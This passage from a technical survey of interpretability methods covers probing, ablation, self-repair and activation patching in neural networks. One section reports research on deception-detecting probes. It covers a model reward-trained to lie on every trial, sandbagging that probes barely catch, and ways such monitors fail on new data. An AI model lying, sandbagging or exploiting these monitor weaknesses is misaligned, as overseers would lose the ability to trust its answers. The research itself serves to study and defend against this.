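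|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |

Both strategies end at −1, so we can't tell them apart from the network's answers, but they require different numbers in memory along the way. Both also need to keep track of earlier signs, since a minus before a bracket reverses the signs inside.

Hupkes and colleagues first examined the 15 units directly. Two of them changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but this gave only hints. They then computed the values that a cumulative and a recursive strategy would each hold in memory after every symbol, and trained linear probes to predict those values from the hidden state. On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers, the predicted and computed values correlated at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted whether the next number should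 be added or subtracted, with an accuracy of 98% to 100% on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% on those of nine.

The GRU did not match the cumulative strategy perfectly. In an expression such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), all the brackets close at the end, so the cumulative strategy never has to return to an earlier sign. These expressions should have been the easier ones, but the probes for the running total did badly on them and very well on the opposite kind, such as (((1 − 2) − 3) − 4). The probes' predictions also drifted slightly with every symbol, whereas a strict running total would change only at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU approximates the cumulative strategy. Their experiment compared only two strategies, both specified in advance, so a third might fit better.

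### From one hidden state to many layers

The classifier needed no change for transformers, but researchers had to rethink which activations to train it on. In a recurrent network, the obvious choice is the hidden state after the last word, whereas a transformer has a separate activation for every token at every layer. *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) is a software library that hides much of this difference. It extracts activations from LSTMs and transformers through one interface and trains the same diagnostic classifiers on either.

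The best-known result from this period concerns BERT, a transformer Google had trained to fill in masked words. Older language software worked as a pipeline in which one program tagged the parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that these steps appear in the same order across BERT's layers.

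They used two measurements on a version with 24 layers. For the first, the probe read a weighted mixture of all the layers:

h = γ·(s₀·h₀ + s₁·h₁ + … + s₂₄·h₂₄)

The weights s₀ to s₂₄ add up to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts the weights and γ together with the probe. The average layer, weighted by s, shows where the probe found the most useful information. With weights of 0.2 on layer 4 and 0.8 on layer 9, the average would be 8.

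The second measurement uses a series of probes. The first reads only layer 0, which holds word vectors without any context, the next reads layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain from each extra layer shows where the model resolves the harder examples. Suppose the score is 80% at layer 0, 90% with layer 1, still 90% with layer 2, and 95% with layer 3. The gains are 10, 0 and 5 points. The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains, (1 × 10 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 15, or about 1.7.

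In both measurements, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was much the same in a 12-layer version of BERT. Grammatical information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. Individual sentences did not always follow the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto a place. Once the probes identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to organisation, meaning the sports team.

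Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and warned that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this study and a related one and found that the pipeline-like separation lacked conclusive support. Using a probe that also accounted for token position, training stage and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those of layer depth. Probing carried over to the transformer, but its most quoted finding there remained in doubt three years later.

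### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, and a sufficiently flexible one could learn the task from scratch, so high accuracy would not show that the network had learned it. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, replaced the real labels with random ones but gave every occurrence of a word the same label. In part-of-speech tagging, "dog" might always be labelled a preposition and "run" an adjective. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

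Hewitt and Liang ran the test with 45 parts of speech on ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that had one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

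The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 points on the random one. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% with random targets and 92.3% with real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced memorising, but the usual remedy, dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. Linear probes had a larger gap between real and random accuracy, but even they could memorise a good deal.

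The control also affects comparisons between layers, on which the BERT result depends. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that this alone may explain its higher accuracy.

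Others disagreed about the remedy. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That is reasonable for measuring the amount of information, but the network's input text already contains all of it. Voita and Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalizes complicated probes. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

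Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, replaced the separate probe with a short trained prefix, a list of vectors placed before the input, that made GPT-2 itself produce the label. The prefix reached 94.3% accuracy on the real part-of-speech task, compared with 94.0% for a probe with a hidden layer and 89.6% for a linear one. It also reached 74.5% on the control task, which made it the least selective of the three.

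Then they reset GPT-2's parameters to random values and repeated the control task. Since the labels are random, a probe that relies only on its own memory should score the same as before. Instead, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for the probe with a hidden layer, from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe, and from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prefix. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, probably because words are easier to tell apart in a trained network's activations. A large gap between accuracy on real and random labels is still good evidence that the probe is not just memorising, but a small gap is harder to interpret because the activations may be responsible for it.

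### Information that the network does not use

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations, and the network may not use that property. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing, since the experimenter trains the probe separately, without reference to the network's original task.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether networks rely on the properties that probes find in them by using training data in which a property never varies. If every sentence in the data is in the past tense, for example, tense cannot help a network with its task. Belinkov reports that probes could still learn to predict such properties from the trained network's activations. Finding a property in the activations is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that the network relies on it.

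Elazar and colleagues approached the question by deleting the property. They trained a linear probe, removed from every activation the component along the probe's weights, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. For a probe with weights w, each removal is

h_new = h − ((w · h) / (w · w))·w

With w = (1, 0), the activation (3, 5) becomes (0, 5), and the old probe can no longer separate the examples. After removing properties such as part of speech, the team measured how much worse the language model became at predicting words. Removing a property that a probe could detect with high accuracy did not necessarily make the predictions much worse. Giulianelli and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion from an LSTM, which handled singular and plural verbs better when they used a probe to correct its hidden state. Both results can be true because the two teams examined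 different models and properties.

The reasoning study by Mehrafarin and Konstas is a recent example of the same gap. For each question, they used the recovering activations to compute a direction, then turned the model's state towards it before the model answered. This raised the average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model from 46% to 85%. But when they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. A single probe per task could tell recovering activations from the others, but no single direction per task that they tried produced the right answers.

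### Deception probes and changed data

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to turn probes into monitors that would flag a language model's dishonest answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. Such a monitor takes little extra compute because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. But it has to work in situations that differ from its training data, because nobody can collect examples of every lie in advance.

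Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using data whose only examples of deception came from role-playing scenarios. The probe's input was the model's layer 15 hidden states, averaged over the tokens of its response. They tested the probe on two insider trading datasets, Report and Confirm, and on a dataset about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The AUROC was 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on sandbagging, the last not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

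To find out why, they computed the principal components of the training activations (the directions along which the activations vary most) and kept the first 100. Probes trained on each test dataset within this reduced space reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The reduced space therefore contained the information, but the role-playing probe relied on directions that did not work elsewhere.

Next they searched for a better selection of components, at each step adding the one that most improved the result on the new data. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing examples. With 8 to 15 components, the probe performed nearly as well as one trained on the new data. This search uses labelled examples from the test domain, so it shows that a good selection exists but does not give a practical way to find it.

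In their practical attempt, they collected the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest for each component. A language model then described the contrast and rated, from 1 to 10, how well it should carry over to other situations. They kept the 19 components that scored 6, the highest score observed, in two separate rounds.

| Test data | All activations | 19 components chosen by description | Best selection, found with test labels |
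|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The method closed 78% of the gap on the first dataset and 25% on the second. On Confirm, the original probe was already so good that the comparison is not very informative. These results all come from one model and one source of training data, and the sandbagging result is still too weak to use in a monitor.

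A probe can also fail because its training labels fit two properties equally well. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, and a user asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting the letter.

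| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained to detect the truth on the honest cases, the first two rows, could have learned either the truth or the required answer, because the two are the same there. In the last two rows they are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 as a detector of the truth has an AUROC of exactly 0.9 as a detector of the required answer.

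Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, until it lied to the rival on every test trial. A probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. The probe had ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, so the low score did not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The same contrast appeared in four other setups with reward-trained models that lied to the rival at least 99.6% of the time.

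The reversal does not always happen. The ally-only probe had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Identical labels do not determine how a probe will behave on new data, and its behavior can differ between models.

Jayabahu also found that refitting a probe for every condition can create differences that a single fixed probe does not show. Llama-3.1-8B received 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Fitting a new probe for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one probe fitted on a reference wording and reused stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on the held-out ally trials. The check in step 5 of the procedure therefore could not distinguish a good truth detector from a reversed one, because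 the held-out data came from the same honest situations as the training data.

The mixed training set was also about twice as large as the ally-only one, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two properties. The bit appeared explicitly in the instructions, and the probe may have read a retained copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4.

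Although the mixed probe could again detect the truth, adding its direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Training the probe on both kinds of trial also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

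## Ablation: removing a part and measuring the loss of function

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Ablation tests for use more directly, by removing one part of the network and measuring how much worse the network performs without it. This takes more access than probing, because the experimenter has to change activations during a computation as well as read them.

### From injured brains to small networks

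The reasoning comes from neurology. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who could say almost nothing but one syllable, and found damage in the left frontal lobe after the patient's death. Neuropsychologists later relied on dissociations, in which an injury destroys one ability and spares another. One such case is weak evidence, since the lost ability may be the harder one. If a second patient shows the reverse pattern, difficulty cannot explain both cases. Many researchers took this "double dissociation" as a sign that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain.

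Around 1990, psychologists began to test this reasoning on small neural networks, which they could damage on purpose. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an Attractor Network*, trained a network to turn the letters of 40 short words into features of their meanings, then removed units or connections. People with deep dyslexia make both errors of meaning, such as reading "peach" as "apricot", and visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot". Damage to almost any part of the network produced both kinds of error, so the combination does not require two separate injuries.

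Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a related network that read concrete and abstract words. Damage to the connections leading from letters to meaning hurt abstract words more. Severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which turn a rough meaning into an exact one, hurt concrete words more. The network thus showed a double dissociation without having a separate part for either kind of word. A dissociation shows that a part contributes more to one task than to another, but not that each task has its own part.

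In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky aimed to trim units that a network did not need. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Removing each unit in turn was slow, so they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient that is 1 when the unit is present and 0 when it is absent. They then estimated the relevance of all units at once from the rate at which the error changes with each coefficient, measured at 1. Other researchers soon pruned individual weights instead, using the curvature of the loss to choose which to remove.

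### What to put in place of the removed part

A later layer needs a number from every part that feeds it, so experimenters must replace the output of the part they remove. They usually use zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input drawn at random. Researchers call this last method resampling. Experimenters can also choose another input that differs from the original in one respect, which lets them use the replacement to trace causes.

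Setting an activation to zero is often not a neutral way to remove it. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next unit subtracts 10 from it, which normally gives a value between −1 and 1. If the experimenter sets the first activation to 0, the next unit gets −10, a value that no input produced in training. The network may then fail because of this strange value and not because it lacks the information the first unit carried. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model.

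The average would be safe in this example, but it can fail in others. If a unit is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, its average is close to 0, a value the unit never takes. A resampled value does occur in normal use, but it may contradict everything else the network has computed about the sentence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is harm from the inserted value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state it never otherwise reaches. To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from using zero, the average or a resampled value must come from spoofing.

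The methods were compared on GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, using sentences in which the model has to supply the right name. As a reference, each activation was also replaced with its value on a matched sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Damage to the model's predictions, as a multiple of the damage from the best constant (median component) | Rank correlation with the matched-sentence results |
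|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Random other input | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Average | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.91 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore caused about 89% of the damage measured with zero ablation. The choice of replacement value also affects which components look important. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) looked for the smallest set of components that can do a task, and had to keep more of them when it replaced the others with zeros than with averages.

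Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the opposite in convolutional image classifiers, where replacing activations with their averages did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros. This may be because the hidden units in these networks turn every negative result into zero, so they often output zero anyway. The safest replacement value therefore depends on the model family.

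### Number units in a recurrent network

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues used ablation to find out how a recurrent network makes verbs agree with their subjects (*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, 2019). Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia text. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Each condition had 600 sentences, and the harder conditions placed a noun that differed in number from the subject between the subject and the verb.

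Only two units, numbered 776 and 988, consistently brought the network close to guessing on these harder sentences.

| Sentence type | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | less than 10% lower |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | less than 10% lower | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet… | 99.2% | 63.7% | less than 10% lower |
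| The boy near the cars kindly greets… | 91.2% | less than 10% lower | 54.0% |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, which is a double dissociation within one network. Lakretz and colleagues had better grounds than a neurologist would for assigning each unit a function, because they could also inspect the units' gates. Each unit stores the subject's number when the subject appears, and its gates then keep later nouns from overwriting it. A third unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and has unusually strong connections to those gates.

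On simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit did not matter. A probe trained on all the other units could still read the subject's number until the next noun overwrote it. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten further units that carry this short-range signal. Removing those ten together harmed performance on the simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

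The choice of test sentences mattered as well. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so testing only on natural text would not have revealed its role.

The team reproduced the key findings in LSTMs trained from other starting points and with other settings. But the mechanism depends on a gated memory that carries the subject's number from word to word. A transformer has no such memory and can attend to the subject when it reaches the verb, so the explanation does not apply to transformers unchanged.

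### Single units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on individual units. They trained three kinds of image classifier, some with correct labels and some with partly or wholly random labels, which a network can only memorise. They then set more and more units to zero in random order. The memorising networks lost accuracy faster. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

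They also tested a common assumption about units that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. For each unit they computed

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes)

A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In a simple network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network it was −0.428. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might mislead researchers about how a network works.

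Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. A unit's selectivity predicted this damage to particular classes well, although it was a poor guide to overall accuracy. Both studies can be right, because a large loss in two classes almost disappears in an average over 365.

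### Attention heads in transformers

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) ablated attention heads in a transformer that translates English into French. They set each of the 96 heads that process the English sentence to zero, one at a time, and measured the BLEU score, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it.

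They next reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. For most layers the score fell little, but it fell 13.56 points for the last of the layers that connect the French output to the English input. BERT, the model from the probing studies, has no layers of this kind, and reducing any one of its 12 layers to one head did not significantly lower its score. The large loss is therefore specific to translation models and others with the same two-part design.

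To remove heads from the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how sensitive the loss was to a multiplier on each head's output, much as Mozer and Smolensky had ranked units thirty years earlier. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeably hurting performance. Removing more made performance drop sharply, even though most heads were dispensable individually.

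### Redundant parts

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two units, max(a, b), and both equal 5. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 5, but setting both to zero makes it 0. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time would see no effect either time and wrongly conclude that neither unit matters.

Removing units one at a time can also overstate their contributions. If the output is the smaller of the two values, min(a, b), removing either unit destroys all of it. The two losses add up to 10, although the output was only 5. Single removals give a correct account only when the contributions add.

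Removing parts in groups solves the problem in principle, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with their size. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this to three "name mover" heads that write the correct name into the output, and identified eight backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name movers lowers the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

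To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by the increase. In the max example, b scores 0 the first time and 5 the second. The ranking picked out the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead started by removing three other heads, which did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the experimenter has to know the main heads in advance.

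### Self-repair

In the max example, the second unit does the same thing before and after the removal. In some language models, though, later parts seem to adjust after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which removes random units during training and so could encourage a network to keep spare copies.

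In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. In a transformer, every head and layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3.

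Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later parts of the model more than made up for the loss. They considered a single clear explanation unlikely.

They did identify two contributors. The first is normalisation, which divides the running total by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and normalisation scales the rest up by 2%, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. This happens without any other part of the model responding to the removal. They estimate that normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the estimate directional.

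The second contributor is erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If the experimenter removes the head, the neuron also stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. This looks as if the neuron repaired 0.7 of the loss.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition of this kind in intact models. The cosine similarity between the changes that neighbouring layers make to the running total averaged about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, and developed during training. It was absent from GPT-2, where researchers first saw self-repair, so this layer-wide pattern cannot account for every case of self-repair.

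### Varying the dose

A removal gives only two measurements, one before and one after, so it cannot show whether a later part switches on in response or was counteracting the removed part all along. To find out, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed the removed signal in steps in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

Researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

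For a given pair, let a be the core neuron's activation on the statement shown to the model and a′ its activation on the partner statement. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is +1 in the normal model and −1 when the neuron takes its value from the partner statement. At the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the neuron no longer separates true from false.

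Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. For the true statement, setting the activation to zero is a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to delete.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later components, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. They had chosen these components beforehand because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie". Within the range from −1 to +1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line:

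contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and the slope γ shows how that contribution changes with the core's signal. One neuron in Gemma had an own contribution of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73, so it contributed −1.06 in the normal model and +0.40 when the core's signal was reversed. The neuron already pushed the model away from the right answer in the normal model, and it pushed less as the signal weakened. Someone who compared only the normal model with the midpoint would see its contribution rise by 0.73 and might mistake this for repair.

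Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. The other 16 were relays, which pass the core's signal on. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range. Slopes tended to be steeper in components whose weights were better aligned with the core's output (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82), but the weights did not indicate the slope's sign.

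They concluded that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the normal model. This would also explain much of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw. Replacing a core neuron with its average gives a dose near 0 over many pairs, but on a single pair it reached 5.1 in size, because the formula divides by Δ, which is small for some pairs. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the random statement is true or false. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change they examined, much less than in the earlier study, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

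They tested the method on components that others had chosen, using the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small. They varied two of the name movers and examined the ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the formula, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier work had found to suppress the token the model is about to predict. Five of the seven were known backup heads, with much shallower slopes, between −0.02 and −0.13.

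The evidence is stronger for a gradual response than for an exactly straight line. A curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses more accurately than a straight line did, and the responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The split of 52 to 16 also reflects how the researchers chose the components. The four larger models did only one task, at a single answer position.

Graded ablation can also reveal a true backup. In max(a, b), with b fixed at 4, b contributes nothing as a falls from 5 to 4, and its contribution rises as a falls further. A backup's response would therefore show a flat stretch and a bend instead of a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues found one curved response among the ten GPT-2 heads, and it straightened when they controlled a second head that passed the signal on. They say their results do not rule out components elsewhere that are inactive in the normal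 model and switch on only after a removal.

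## Causal intervention: swapping internal states between runs

Ablation shows how much a network depends on a part but little about what the part contributes, for which causal intervention gives more specific evidence. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If the inputs differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the copied activation changes the verb, then that activation carried the subject's grammatical number. The method needs the same access to the network as ablation, plus a well-chosen second input.

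### Direct and indirect effects

The theory behind the method, causal mediation analysis, comes from statistics. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

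Let Y(d, a) be a patient's recovery when the drug is d (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) and the aspirin intake is a. Let A₁ be the aspirin this patient takes when treated, and A₀ the amount when untreated. Then:

total effect = Y(1, A₁) − Y(0, A₀)

direct effect = Y(1, A₀) − Y(0, A₀)

indirect effect = Y(0, A₁) − Y(0, A₀)

To measure the indirect effect, a doctor would withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. If recovery is 3 × drug + 2 × aspirin, and taking the drug raises aspirin from 0 to 1, the total effect is 5, the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is 2.

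The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in a linear system like this one, but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing at the untreated level of aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

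Much of Pearl's paper concerns the assumptions needed to estimate these effects from groups, because a doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. An experimenter, however, can run a neural network twice under identical conditions. The treatment becomes a change to the input, the mediator an activation, and the outcome the network's output. Y(0, A₁) is then the output of a run on the original input with one activation overwritten by its value from the run on the changed input.

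### Correcting an LSTM's memory of the subject

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), a forerunner of the method in language models, used a probe to change the state of an LSTM, a recurrent network. The LSTM was the same size as the one Lakretz and colleagues ablated. On a similar test of verb agreement, it was correct on 78.1% of natural sentences and 70.7% of nonsense sentences made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type.

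To find where the LSTM went wrong, they trained probes to predict the verb's number from its hidden states, memory cells and gates. On the second layer's memory cell, the probes averaged 91% accuracy for sentences the LSTM later got right and 65% for those it got wrong. They then trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the other positions, using sentences with five words between subject and verb, the third of which was a noun that differed in number from the subject.

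The probes did worse on the failed sentences at the subject and the word after it, before the misleading noun had appeared, so the LSTM had stored the number badly from the start. On the successful sentences, a probe trained at the subject transferred poorly to later words, while probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb transferred well to one another's positions. The LSTM seems to hold the number in one form at the subject and in a more stable form afterwards.

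Giulianelli and colleagues then paused the LSTM just after the subject, compared the probes' predictions with the correct number, and moved the hidden states and memory cells slightly to reduce the error:

h_new = h − 0.5 × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to h)

For a logistic probe with cross-entropy error, the gradient with respect to the activation is (p − y)·w, where p is the predicted probability of "plural" and y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The earlier probe, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, classified the activation (0.5, 1) as singular with p = 0.27. If the subject is in fact plural, the gradient is −0.73 × (2, −1). Subtracting half of it moves the activation to about (1.23, 0.63), which raises p to 0.70.

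After this one adjustment, the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense ones. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", it had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but after the adjustment it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. Its predictions for the other words hardly changed, so the adjustment had not simply disrupted the network.

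The intervention provides evidence that the LSTM uses the information the probe reads, which probing alone could not do. It cannot repair a network in use, because the researchers had to supply the correct number for every sentence.

### From mediation analysis to activation patching

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied Pearl's definitions to transformers, mainly GPT-2. They measured the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the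 word "nurse", set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", and recomputed the ratio.

They also patched attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 heads had as large an effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from the effect of patching them together by at most 11.3%. The broad findings held for two other autoregressive transformers and, less strongly, for three masked models such as BERT. The head experiments require attention weights, so they would not work on a recurrent network without attention, but the neuron experiments would work on any network with activations.

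Researchers now usually call the procedure activation patching. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, who built a browser tool for teaching it to non-experts, describe it with two prompts:

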